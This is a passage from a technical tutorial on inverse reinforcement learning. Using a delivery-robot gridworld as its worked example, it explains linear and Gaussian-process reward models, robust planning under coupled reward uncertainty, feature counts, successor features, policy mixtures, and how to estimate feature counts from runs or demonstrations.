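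Abbeel and Ng compared this with three kinds of direct imitation. The first copied the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule for each region. One always took the expert's most common action there, and the other chose actions at random with the expert's frequencies. The reward-based method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than direct imitation needed. It needed fewer still when the researchers specified which regions had non-zero weights.

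The rules for whole regions also generalise to cells that the expert never visited, and at first they did better than copying cell by cell. But they never reached the expert's performance, because the best action can vary within a region even when the reward does not. For example, an agent heading for a neighbouring region may need to go east from one cell and north from another. An agent that shares rewards across a region and then plans a route can still choose different actions in different cells.

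The test favours the linear method in two ways. The true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the learner had. The reported performance is also for the best policy in the set the algorithm returned, and picking that policy requires knowing the true reward or having a person inspect the candidates.

### States that only look alike

Shared features cause errors when they group states whose true rewards differ, such as when the owner has reseeded G1 but not G2. The modeled difference between the two rewards has zero variance for every Σ, so more demonstrations in G1 also make the posterior more certain about the reward in G2, even when the inferred reward for G2 is wrong.

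A less rigid model gives each state-action pair its own small, independent reward term with variance τ². The covariance of the rewards becomes ΦΣΦᵀ + τ²I, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the grass weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and τ² = 0.25. The correlation between G1 and G2 is then 1/1.25 = 0.8 instead of 1. If the distributions are normal, learning that G1 has a reward of −1 changes the expected reward of G2 to −0.8 and its variance to 0.45. A larger τ² protects better against missing features, but each demonstration then provides less information about unvisited states.

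### The Gaussian-process view

If the weights are normally distributed, the rewards of any finite set of states are jointly normal with covariance ΦΣΦᵀ. The reward function is therefore a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel, the function that gives the covariance between the rewards of states i and j, is φᵢᵀΣφⱼ.

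One can also choose a kernel directly, without starting from weights. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀΛ(x − x′))

where x and x′ are the feature lists of two states, β sets the variance, and the diagonal matrix Λ sets how much each feature matters. The closer two states are in their relevant features, the more similar their rewards should be. With Λ equal to the identity matrix, the dry and wet cells have a correlation of exp(−½), or about 0.61, which is close to the linear model's 0.71.

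The two kernels differ more in how they extrapolate. Suppose the only feature is the number of metres of grass in a crossing. In the linear model, a ten-metre crossing has exactly ten times the reward of a one-metre crossing, so the correlation between the two rewards is 1. With Levine and colleagues' kernel and Λ = 1, the correlation is practically zero. With that kernel, demonstrations on short crossings would leave the reward for long ones about as uncertain as before.

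Levine and colleagues predict rewards in unvisited states by first estimating the reward at a set of reference points, often the features of the states in the demonstrations. The reward of any other state is then a weighted sum of these estimates, with weights that depend on the kernel. The method also learns Λ from the demonstrations. An entry of zero removes a feature, which helps when the feature is irrelevant but gives states that differ only in that feature the same reward. To avoid such ties between reference points, the researchers add noise to the points' positions, which keeps the correlations below 1.

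In one test of inverse reinforcement learning with a Gaussian process reward, people demonstrated driving fast where possible but slowing down near police cars. The learned reward correctly penalised speeding near the police, while earlier methods did not capture the relationship accurately. A linear reward would need a hand-made feature for "fast and near police".

This flexibility requires more data. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) compared a linear reward with a Gaussian process and found that the linear version needed fewer examples when suitable features were available. The Gaussian process could work with much less expressive features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) points out that the Gaussian process still depends on features that put similar states close together, and adds more Gaussian-process layers to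 learn a better representation.

The linear kernel can also measure how uncertain a language model's reward is. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the output of a reward model's last hidden layer as φ and define the uncertainty of a response's reward as

b √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), with M = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ

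The sum runs over the responses in the training data, and b and λ are positive constants. M⁻¹ acts as the weights' covariance. For example, if λ = 1 and the training data contain only the dry cell's features, (1, 0), then φᵀM⁻¹φ falls from 1 to 0.5 for the dry cell and from 2 to 1.5 for the wet one. Uncertainty stays high for responses unlike the training data. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, so the formula is approximate for real networks.

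### Independent and coupled uncertainty

Robust planning looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst reward function in a set of plausible ones. Much of this research uses rectangular sets, in which each state's reward can vary within its own range independently of the others. Rectangular sets leave out any connection that shared features create between the rewards of different states.

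For example, suppose the delivery robot's owner either minds grass, with weights of −5 for grass and −1 for pavement, or minds noise on the pavement, with the two weights swapped. Delivery is worth 10 in both cases. The short route has a return of −1 − 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 2.6 in the first case and −5 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 2.2 in the second. A rectangular set of weights also includes −5 for both grass and pavement, which gives a return of −1.4. A robot that could refuse the job would then stay at home because of a reward function that neither owner has.

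*Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) also objects that rectangular sets let the worst case occur in every state at once, which rarely happens in practice. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) addresses this by limiting how many states can deviate from their expected parameters. This prevents the most extreme combinations but does not describe which states are alike.

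Researchers mostly assume rectangularity because it makes computation easier. A planner can then find the worst reward for each state separately and work backwards from later states to earlier ones. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that applying this procedure to a coupled set gives the answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the example, the procedure would give −1.4 even if the planner had specified only the two real possibilities.

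When only the rewards are uncertain, rectangularity is unnecessary. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that the return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Its worst case is therefore the minimum of a linear function over the set of possible rewards, and for a finite list of reward functions one can find the best robust policy with a linear program. Uncertain transition probabilities are harder because the return is not linear in them. A disadvantage of coupled rewards is that the best robust policy may depend on where the agent starts.

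Gadot and colleagues compared two planners on a small problem. The rectangular planner limited the deviation of each state's reward separately, while the coupled planner set a single limit on the deviation of the whole reward function. They tested both on 1,000 rewards drawn from a normal distribution in which the rewards of different states were correlated, without giving either planner the covariance matrix. Over a range of limits, the coupled planner did better on the worst 5% of test rewards and was less sensitive to the choice of limit. This is evidence that even crude coupling can help, but it comes from one small problem, and the paper's larger experiments did not include a rectangular planner.

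A similar choice arises in training language models from human preferences. A common precaution is to reduce each response's reward according to how uncertain that reward is. Zhang, Ton and colleagues instead take the worst case over weights shared by all responses, and prove that this is less pessimistic. Weights that give one response a low reward may give another a high one, so no single set of weights need be the worst case for every response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also takes the worst case over shared weights.

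Assuming independence can, however, understate uncertainty. The long delivery route crosses pavement at steps 0, 1 and 2. If pavement has a single weight w with variance 1, its contribution to the return is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)w, with a standard deviation of 2.71. If the three cells had independent rewards with the same variance, errors would partly cancel and the standard deviation would be √(1 + 0.81 + 0.6561), or about 1.57. Averaging over plausible rewards while wrongly treating them as independent would therefore underestimate the standard deviation by 42%.

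## Turning expected return into a dot product

The factor 2.71 in that calculation, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, is the long route's feature count for pavement. It is the number of paved cells the robot crosses, with each later step counting 10% less than the one before. A policy has one such count for each feature. If μ is the list of these counts, the expected return is a dot product:

ρ = w · μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

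One can derive this by adding up features step by step along each run, or by adding up the visits to each state-action pair. Both give the same result, but they suggest different ways to compute μ.

### Adding up by time

Abbeel and Ng start from the definition of expected return and substitute the linear reward. With features of state-action pairs, their derivation is:

ρ = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

= E[Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ)]

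= w · E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= w · μ

The second line replaces each reward with its weighted features. The third line moves w outside the sum, because the weights are the same at every step, and outside the average, because they do not depend on which run occurs. The last line defines μ.

Abbeel and Ng conclude that a policy's feature counts determine its expected return. Two policies with equal counts therefore have equal expected returns for every w, even if they never visit the same cells. For example, a route over G2 instead of G1 would have the same counts as the short route if it reached T at the same step.

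This derivation does not use the Markov assumption. If a robot chooses its actions based on where it has been, its expected return is still the dot product of w and its feature counts.

### Adding up by state and action

The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s:

u(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)]

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Instead of going through a run in order, one can group together all the steps with the same state and action. They all earn the same reward, so the pair contributes u(s, a) r(s, a) to the expected return, and the total is ρ = uᵀr. This holds for any reward function, linear or not. Substituting r = Φw gives the form that Brown and colleagues use:

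ρ = uᵀr = uᵀΦw = (Φᵀu)ᵀw = μᵀw

The only new step is to multiply u by Φ before multiplying by w, which is valid because matrix multiplication is associative. Each feature count in μ = Φᵀu is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's occupancy times the feature's value for that pair.

On the long route, u is 1 for taking the long route in S, 0.9 for P1, 0.81 for P2, 0.729 for T and 0 for the other three pairs. The pavement column of Φ selects the first three of these numbers, which add up to 2.71. μ contains only this total, so unlike the occupancies in u, it doesn't show how much each cell contributes. If the reward is in the span of Φ, μᵀw still gives the correct return. But if the owner has reseeded G1 and minds tracks there more than in G2, μᵀw may not give the correct return, although uᵀr still does.

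Notation varies between papers. Abbeel and Ng use μ for feature counts, while *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses it for occupancy.

### Solving for the counts

Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can compute the occupancies exactly. Let d(s) be the total occupancy of state s, summed over its actions. A robot can be in state s′ either because the run starts there or because it moved there on the previous step. In the second case it arrives one step later, which multiplies the contribution by γ. This gives the flow equation:

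d(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a), where u(s, a) = π(a | s) d(s)

Each state has one such equation, and all of them are linear in d. On the short route, d is 1 in S, 0.9 in G1 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in T. After the delivery, the robot stays in the end state forever, so that state's equation contains its own occupancy: d(end) = 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.9 d(end), which gives d(end) = 7.29.

Brown and colleagues use the flow equation as a constraint on u when they search for a policy. Any non-negative u that satisfies it is the occupancy of some policy, and dividing u(s, a) by d(s) gives the probability of action a in state s. This division is undefined in a state that the policy never reaches, such as G2, because d(s) is zero. We can choose any action there, since it has no effect on the return.

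The other exact method solves one Bellman equation per feature. It treats feature i as if it were the reward and computes ψᵢ(s), the expected discounted sum of that feature from state s onwards:

ψᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ φᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ψᵢ(s′) ]

One can compute the values for pavement on the long route by working backwards from the delivery. The value is 0 in T, 1 in P2, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 in P1 and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 in S. Averaging ψᵢ over the start distribution gives μᵢ.

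Both methods compute parts of the same product. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the policy, and let Φ_π hold the features of each state, averaged over the policy's actions. Then

ρ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP_π)⁻¹ Φ_π w

Multiplying from the right gives the value function for one reward. This is ordinary policy evaluation, and it must be repeated whenever w changes. Multiplying from the left gives the state occupancies for one start distribution, which work with any reward. Multiplying the two middle factors first gives the feature counts from every possible starting state, which work with any start distribution and any weights, but only for the chosen features. This last option requires solving k linear systems, but they all share the matrix I − γP_π, which needs factorising only once.

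### The two delivery routes

The owner's weights so far have been (−3, −1, 10). Dividing them by 5 gives (−0.6, −0.2, 2), which ranks all policies the same way. Suppose another owner minds grass more and has the weights (−1, −0.2, 2). The feature counts are the same for both owners:

| | Grass | Pavement | Delivery | Return, w = (−1, −0.2, 2) | Return, w = (−0.6, −0.2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
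| Short route | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Long route | 0 | 2.71 | 0.729 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

For example, the short route's return with a grass weight of −1 is −1 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 + 2 × 0.81 = 0.52.

The difference between two policies' returns is the dot product of w with the difference between their expected feature counts, which shows how much each feature contributes. With a grass weight of −1, the long route gains 0.9 by avoiding the grass but loses 0.342 by crossing more pavement and 0.162 by delivering later, for a net advantage of 0.396.

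The two losses add up to 0.504 whatever the grass weight is, so the routes are equally good when that weight is −0.504/0.9 = −0.56. The short route is better above this threshold, and the long route is better below it. The original owner's weight of −0.6 is close to the threshold, so small changes to the model can reverse that owner's ranking.

### Successor features

Ng and Russell used the same decomposition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, before Abbeel and Ng named the counts. If Vᵢ is the value function of a fixed policy when the reward is feature i alone, then the policy's value function for the whole reward is

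V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + … + wₖVₖ(s)

These Vᵢ are the ψᵢ above. Ng and Russell wanted V to be linear in the weights so that they could find the weights by linear programming. Vaidyanath's review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that their estimates of V from sampled trajectories are also linear in the weights, so linear programming works without a model of the transitions.

The successor features of Barreto and colleagues, written ψ(s, a), are the expected feature counts from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. The expected return from taking that action is ψ(s, a) · w. In the delivery example, the successor features of the two actions in S are the two rows of counts in the table. From G1, the counts are (1, 0, 0.9). With a grass weight of −1, entering G1 gives a reward of −1, but the expected return from G1 is −1 + 2 × 0.9 = 0.8.

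Barreto and colleagues developed successor features as a generalisation of Peter Dayan's earlier successor representation, which describes each state by a prediction of how often every other state will follow. The successor representation is equivalent to successor features with one feature for each state. Barreto and colleagues note that if only a few transitions have non-zero rewards, one feature for each of those transitions is enough.

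Barreto and colleagues combine several policies by storing each one's successor features. Given a new w, they compute every action's return under each stored policy, and in each state the agent takes the action with the highest of these returns. If every computed return is within ε of the true one, the combined policy's return is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy, from any state and first action. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bound is 20ε, so errors of 0.01 could lower the return by up to 0.2.

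Definitions differ on whether to count the features of the starting state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, starts with the features of the next state. By that definition, the short route's counts from S are (1, 0, 0.9) and the long route's are (0, 1.9, 0.81). Multiplying these by γ and adding the features of S gives the counts that include the starting state. With a grass weight of −1, the returns become 0.8 and 1.24 instead of 0.52 and 0.916. The ranking stays the same because both routes start in the same cell, but comparing counts that use different definitions would give wrong answers.

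### What has to stay fixed

A list of feature counts describes one policy in one environment. If the owner's weights change, μ stays the same as long as the robot keeps to its route, but if the robot replans for the new weights, it may take the other route, which has different counts. So although the return of each fixed route is linear in w, the return of the best route is not. With the other weights at −0.2 and 2, the best return for a grass weight g is the larger of 0.916 and 0.9g + 1.42. This maximum is constant up to g = −0.56 and then rises.

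The counts also depend on the transition probabilities. Suppose rain makes G1 so slippery that each attempt to leave it fails with probability 0.5, and the robot has to try again on the next step. The short route's counts change from (0.9, 1, 0.81) to about (1.64, 1, 0.74), because the robot spends longer on the grass and delivers later. With a grass weight of −1, the route's return falls from 0.52 to −0.36, although neither the policy nor the owner's preferences have changed.

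The counts also depend on the start distribution, but anyone who has successor features for every state can average them over a new start distribution. A new discount factor requires new counts. With γ = 0.8, the counts are (0.8, 1, 0.64) for the short route and (0, 2.44, 0.512) for the long one. The owner with a grass weight of −0.6 now gets 0.6 from the short route and 0.536 from the long one, so the short route is better, whereas the long route was better with γ = 0.9.

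### Equal counts, different risks

The identity applies only to the average return. Let F be the discounted sum of features in a single run, which varies from run to run. The return of that run is w · F. Its average is w · μ because μ is the average of F, but its variance is

Var(w · F) = wᵀ Cov(F) w

Cov(F) is the covariance matrix of the feature sums, and one cannot calculate it from μ.

Suppose the grass feature measures metres of grass and the short route crosses exactly one metre. Another route of the same length passes a gate that is open half the time. The robot crosses no grass if the gate is open and two metres if it is shut. Both routes therefore have the same expected feature counts, μ = (0.9, 1, 0.81), and, with a grass weight of −1, the same expected return of 0.52. The short route returns 0.52 every time, while the gate route returns either 1.42 or −0.38, with a standard deviation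 of 0.9. An owner who wants to avoid low returns would prefer the short route, but μ is the same for both.

Recording Cov(F) along with μ would let us compute the variance of the return for any weights, but the probability that the return falls below some limit depends on the whole distribution of F.

This variance comes from chance events during a run and exists even if the weights are known exactly. Separately, uncertainty about the weights creates variance in the expected return, which one can calculate from μ, as in the pavement example.

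### Discounts, deadlines and long-run averages

Liu and colleagues multiply returns and occupancies by 1 − γ. The occupancies then sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and the return is the average reward under it. In the delivery example, this divides everything by 10. The short route's counts become (0.09, 0.1, 0.081), and its return with a grass weight of −1 becomes 0.052. The ranking of policies stays the same, but comparing one policy's normalised counts with another's unnormalised counts would be a serious error.

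With a finite horizon, the sum stops after T steps. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) allows a discount factor of 1 in this case, which weights all steps equally. The short route's counts are then (1, 1, 1) and the long route's are (0, 3, 1). The policy may also depend on the time step, since the best action can change as fewer steps remain. The dot product is still valid because the derivation by time works for any number of steps. Gammelli and colleagues use this finite-horizon form with a discount and a separate μ for each starting state.

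The horizon has to be long enough to include the events that matter. If it covers only steps 0, 1 and 2, the long route ends before the delivery and its discounted counts are (0, 2.71, 0). With a grass weight of −1, its return is −0.542 while the short route's is still 0.52, so cutting off one step reverses the ranking.

For a process that continues indefinitely, one can also use the average reward per step. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* does this for a very large population of agents, holding the distribution of the population over the states fixed at the one seen in the demonstrations. The feature counts become long-run averages:

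μ = lim (1/T) E[φ(s₀, a₀) + … + φ(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})] as T → ∞

The occupancy of a state-action pair is now the long-run fraction of steps on which it occurs. The flow equation no longer includes a start distribution or discount factor, so it only requires the flow into each state to equal the flow out. These fractions may not exist, or may depend on where the process starts. The paper rules this out by assuming ergodicity, which roughly means that under any given policy the process settles into a single long-run pattern.

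For a robot that makes one delivery and then stops, every long-run average is zero, so both routes score the same on this measure. If the robot instead returns to S on the step after each delivery and collects another parcel, one cycle takes three steps by the short route and four by the long route. The average counts are then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 3/4, 1/4). For the owner with a grass weight of −0.6, the average reward per step is 0.4 on the short route and 0.35 on the long route. The long route was better for a single discounted delivery, but the short route allows more deliveries in the same time. With a grass weight of −1, the long route is still better, at 0.35 per step against 0.27.

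### Counting steps after the end

The discounted occupancies of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), because every step contributes its full discount to some state-action pair. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10. This includes the end state, where the robot spends 7.29 discounted steps after taking the short route and 6.561 after taking the long one. Without the end state, the totals are 2.71 and 3.439.

The owner's three features are all zero in the end state, so the end state does not affect their counts. It does matter if the reward includes a constant c for every step. If the end state also receives this constant, both routes gain 10c and the ranking stays the same. If the constant stops at the delivery, the short route gains 2.71c and the long route 3.439c, so a positive c favours longer episodes and a negative c favours shorter ones.

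For example, an owner with a grass weight of −0.5 gets 0.97 from the short route and 0.916 from the long one. Adding 0.1 for every step up to and including the delivery changes these returns to 1.241 and 1.26, so the long route becomes better. The bonus is the same in every cell, but a longer route collects it more times. If the robot could wait in S forever, its discounted bonuses would add up to 10 times the bonus for one step. Adding five to every reward is therefore guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the end state receives the five as well.

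The same problem can occur when features come from recordings. Software often stops recording when a task ends, which in effect sets all later features to zero. If the features include a constant, its count then depends on how long each run takes, and its weight affects how the policies rank. It can be reasonable either to count features after the task ends or to leave them out, but the demonstrations and the policies being compared have to follow the same rule.

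### Mixing policies

Abbeel and Ng combine two policies by flipping a biased coin once, at the start of a run. With probability λ the agent follows policy π₁ until the end, and otherwise it follows π₂. Since μ is an average over runs, the counts of the mixture are

μ = λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂)

If the delivery robot chooses each route half the time, its expected feature counts are (0.45, 1.855, 0.7695). With a grass weight of −1, its expected return is 0.718, halfway between the two routes' returns of 0.52 and 0.916. No single run has a grass count of 0.45, because the robot either crosses G1 or avoids it.

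Flipping a new coin at every step is not the same as choosing one policy at the start. Suppose a robot passes two junctions in a row. One policy turns left at both, the other turns right at both, and each makes a delivery at step 2. Turning in different directions at the two junctions leads into a pond. Choosing one policy at the start always leads to a delivery, so the delivery count is 0.81. With a new coin flip at each junction, half the runs end in the pond and the count falls to 0.405.

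One can nevertheless get the mixture's counts from an ordinary policy that looks only at the current state. The flow equation is linear in the occupancies, so a weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The policy that corresponds to this average chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = [λu₁(s, a) + (1 − λ)u₂(s, a)] / [λd₁(s) + (1 − λ)d₂(s)]

At the first junction, this gives each direction a probability of 1/2. After a left turn, it always turns left again, because only the left-turning policy reaches that second junction. When both policies reach a state, the one that spends more discounted time there has more influence on the choice of action.

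Every mixture of attainable counts is also attainable, so the attainable counts form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. For the delivery robot, this set is the segment between (0.9, 1, 0.81) and (0, 2.71, 0.729), and the probability of choosing the short route determines the position along it. In a larger problem with finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and each corner gives the counts of some policy that never randomises.

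With k features, a mixture of at most k + 1 corner policies can reach any point in this set. Abbeel and Ng use a similar result to reduce how many candidate policies a designer has to inspect. Their algorithm may return many policies, but some mixture of at most k + 1 of them comes as close to the expert's feature counts as any mixture of all of them.

If the weights are known, a mixture never has a higher expected return than the best policy in it, because its return is an average of the individual policies' returns. Mixing is useful for matching an expert whose behaviour varies, or for hedging against uncertain weights. A planner can search over all policies, including mixtures, with a linear program, because the flow equation and the return are both linear in the occupancies.

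## Estimating feature counts from data

The flow equation requires the transition probabilities and has one unknown for each state. Often nobody knows these probabilities, or there are too many states to list. One can then estimate the feature counts by running the policy, on the robot or in a simulator, and averaging the results. This is the Monte Carlo method:

1. Draw a start state from p₀, run the policy for H steps and record the features at each step.
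2. Multiply the features at step t by γᵗ and add them up, which gives one list of k numbers per run.
3. Repeat this m times and average the m lists.

As a formula, with j numbering the runs:

μ̂ = (1/m) Σⱼ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ʲ⁾, aₜ⁽ʲ⁾)

For example, on the short delivery route in the rain, each attempt to leave G1 fails with probability 0.5. If the robot spends 1, 1, 2 and 3 steps on the grass in four runs, the discounted grass sums are 0.9, 0.9, 1.71 and 2.44, which average 1.49. The discounted delivery sums average 0.75. The true expected counts are 1.64 for grass and 0.74 for delivery.

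The grass sum has a standard deviation of 0.95 between runs, so the standard error of the average over m runs is 0.95/√m, which is 0.48 for four runs and 0.095 for 100. Each additional decimal place of precision requires 100 times as many runs. Averaging more runs does not correct errors caused by wrong transition probabilities in the simulator.

### Counts from demonstrations

The same formula estimates the expert's counts from demonstrations instead of runs. It uses only the recorded features, so it doesn't require knowing the expert's policy. But demonstrations are usually scarce. In their driving simulation, Abbeel and Ng estimated the counts for each driving style from a single two-minute drive, recorded ten times a second.

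Boularias and Chaib-draa (2010) found in *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* that the quality of learned policies is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated feature counts. They argue that simple averaging works well only if the demonstrations cover all the states or the environment is nearly deterministic. It also does not use the transition probabilities, even when they are known.

Suppose the owner demonstrates the short route once in the rain and happens to need three steps to cross G1. Averaging over this one demonstration gives an estimated grass count of 2.44. But the demonstration also shows which action the owner takes in every cell along the route. If the owner always takes the same action in the same cell, anyone who knows how slippery G1 is can solve the flow equation to get the exact expected grass count, 1.64.

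Boularias and Chaib-draa use this idea in states that appear in the demonstrations. In other states, they assume that the expert acts optimally under the current weight estimates. This approach improved the learned policies, most of all in highly random environments. However, it makes the expert's estimated counts depend on the weights being learned, so the learning problem can have several local optima, and each iteration has to find two optimal policies instead of one.

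### Where to stop a run

A run has to end at some point, but the definition of μ includes all later steps. If every feature is between 0 and 1, the steps from H onwards can add at most

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ)

to any count. Setting this equal to an acceptable error ε gives the truncation rule that Abbeel and Ng use:

H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ))

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 43.7, so 44 steps are enough. For γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes 688 steps. The rule covers the worst case, a feature that keeps its maximum value forever. On dry ground, the delivery robot collects nothing after step 3, so four steps give the exact counts.

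Truncation can only lower the counts of non-negative features, and collecting more runs does not reduce this error. The error matters most when one compares a truncated count with a complete one. Suppose a feature equals 1 on every step and the demonstrations stop after ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the expert's count is 6.5, while a policy that behaves the same way but runs forever has a count of 10. Boularias and Chaib-draa list this mismatch among the problems with common IRL algorithms, which compare finite demonstrations with infinite-horizon counts. One remedy is to cut off the policy's runs at the same step.

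### How many runs are enough

Abbeel and Ng derive a sufficient number of demonstrations from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. If the features are between 0 and 1, each discounted sum is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ rescales it to between 0 and 1. For feature i and any τ > 0, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

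P((1 − γ)|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m)

The probability that at least one of the k counts has an error this large is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities (the union bound), which is at most 2k exp(−2τ²m).

Abbeel and Ng choose τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). If no error exceeds this limit, each count is within ε/(2√k) of its true value, and the whole list is within ε/2 in Euclidean distance. Requiring the failure probability to be at most δ and solving for m gives

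m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm. The remaining ε/2 allows for the learner's own failure to match the estimated counts exactly. Together, the two halves guarantee that the learned policy's return is within ε of the expert's, for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

Only evaluating a given policy takes fewer runs. If every count is within ε, the return is also within ε for all such weights, so one can set τ = (1 − γ)ε. This gives m ≥ log(2k/δ)/(2(ε(1 − γ))²), which is smaller by a factor of 4k. The table compares the requirements for k = 3, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. Its last row applies Hoeffding's inequality directly to the return for one w chosen before seeing the data.

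| Guarantee | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy comes within ε of the expert | 2,900 | 287,000 |
| One policy's return is within ε for every w | 240 | 23,900 |
| One policy's return is within ε for a single w | 185 | 18,400 |

With three features, a guarantee for every weight vector takes only 30% more runs than a guarantee for one, because the number of features, k, appears only inside the logarithm. The wider guarantee matters in IRL because the weights are often inferred from the same demonstrations as the counts. A bound for a w fixed in advance does not apply to a w chosen to fit those data.

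An ε of 1 would be too large to distinguish the returns of the delivery robot's two routes. The absolute values of the weights (−1, −0.2, 2) sum to 3.2, and after dividing the weights by 3.2, the returns differ by only 0.12.

But these bounds usually overstate how many runs are necessary. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the discounted sums, here 0 to 10, so it allows for the most variable distribution in that range, which has half the runs at each end and a standard deviation of 5. The grass sum in the rain has a standard deviation of 0.95, so the same standard error takes 27 times fewer runs. On dry ground, all runs of a route are identical, so a single run gives the exact counts. The union bound also adds up the k failure probabilities as if the errors never occurred together.

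For Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, with k = 64, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about ten million demonstrations even for ε = 1. In practice, a few demonstrations were enough to come close to the expert's performance. One reason is that a policy can be good even when the estimated counts are inaccurate, as long as the errors do not change which actions look best.

In practice, the standard error calculated from the runs is usually more informative than the bound, but it can be badly wrong when a feature is rare.

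### How errors reach the return

The error in the estimated return is the dot product of the weights and the errors in the counts:

ρ̂ − ρ = w · (μ̂ − μ)

If delivery has a weight of 2 and pavement has a weight of −0.2, an error of 0.1 in the delivery count changes the return by 0.2, while the same error in the pavement count changes it by 0.02.

Errors in the estimated counts of different features can add up or cancel when the return is calculated. In the rain, a run with more steps on the grass also delivers later, so a sample with too many such runs makes the estimated grass count too high and the delivery count too low. Both errors lower the estimated return when grass has a negative weight and delivery a positive one. The standard error of the mean of w · F across runs, where F is each run's discounted feature sum, accounts for these combined effects. Adding up the features' separate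 standard errors ignores any cancellation.

Rare features with large weights, such as collisions, are the most dangerous to misestimate. Suppose the long route is busy on a dry day, and the robot bumps into a pedestrian in P1 on one run in 200 before carrying on. A bump has a weight of −100. The expected count of bumps is only 0.9/200 = 0.0045, but it lowers the long route's return by 0.45. With a grass weight of −1, that return falls from 0.916 to 0.466, which makes the short route better, at 0.52.

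There is a 61% chance that 100 simulated runs of the long route include no bump. The estimated return is then 0.916, and the long route wrongly appears better. The standard error calculated from these runs is zero because they are all identical. If exactly one run includes a bump, the estimate falls to 0.016, which is too low by as much as the first estimate was too high. Reducing the true standard error to 0.05 would take about 16,000 runs.

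A count of zero therefore needs an upper limit. If an event does not occur in m independent runs, its probability is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. For 100 runs that is 3%, so bumps could still lower the return by as much as 2.7.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving data, for example, the demonstration of careful driving included no collisions in 1,200 samples. Even if the samples were independent, this would be compatible with a collision in one sample out of 400, or one every 40 seconds. Consecutive samples are very similar, so the drive contains even less information. It is credible that the driver rarely crashes because we know the driver was trying not to.

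Errors in the expert's counts can also distort the inferred weights. Boularias and Chaib-draa prove for one IRL algorithm, maximum margin planning, that the error in the weights approaches zero as the error in the counts does, provided the algorithm penalises large weights. Without that penalty, a small change in the counts can make the inferred weights jump.

### Reweighting another policy's runs

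Sometimes one cannot run the policy. A hospital, for example, cannot try a treatment policy on patients just to estimate its feature counts, but it has records of what its doctors did. Estimating one policy's feature counts from data that another policy produced is called off-policy estimation.

Importance weighting keeps the recorded runs but gives more weight to those that the new policy would be more likely to produce. If b is the policy that produced the data and π is the one to evaluate, the weight of a run is

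[π(a₀ | s₀)/b(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁)] × …

The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel out and don't need to be known. The estimate is again an average over runs, with each run's discounted feature sum multiplied by that run's weight.

Suppose the delivery robot took the short route in 90% of its recorded runs and we want the feature counts for the long route. Each long run has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and each short run has a weight of 0. If N of 100 runs are long, the estimated pavement count is 10 × 2.71 × N / 100 = 0.271N. N is 10 on average, which gives the correct count of 2.71, but it has a standard deviation of 3, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.81. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 100 removes this error here, though in general it introduces a small bias.

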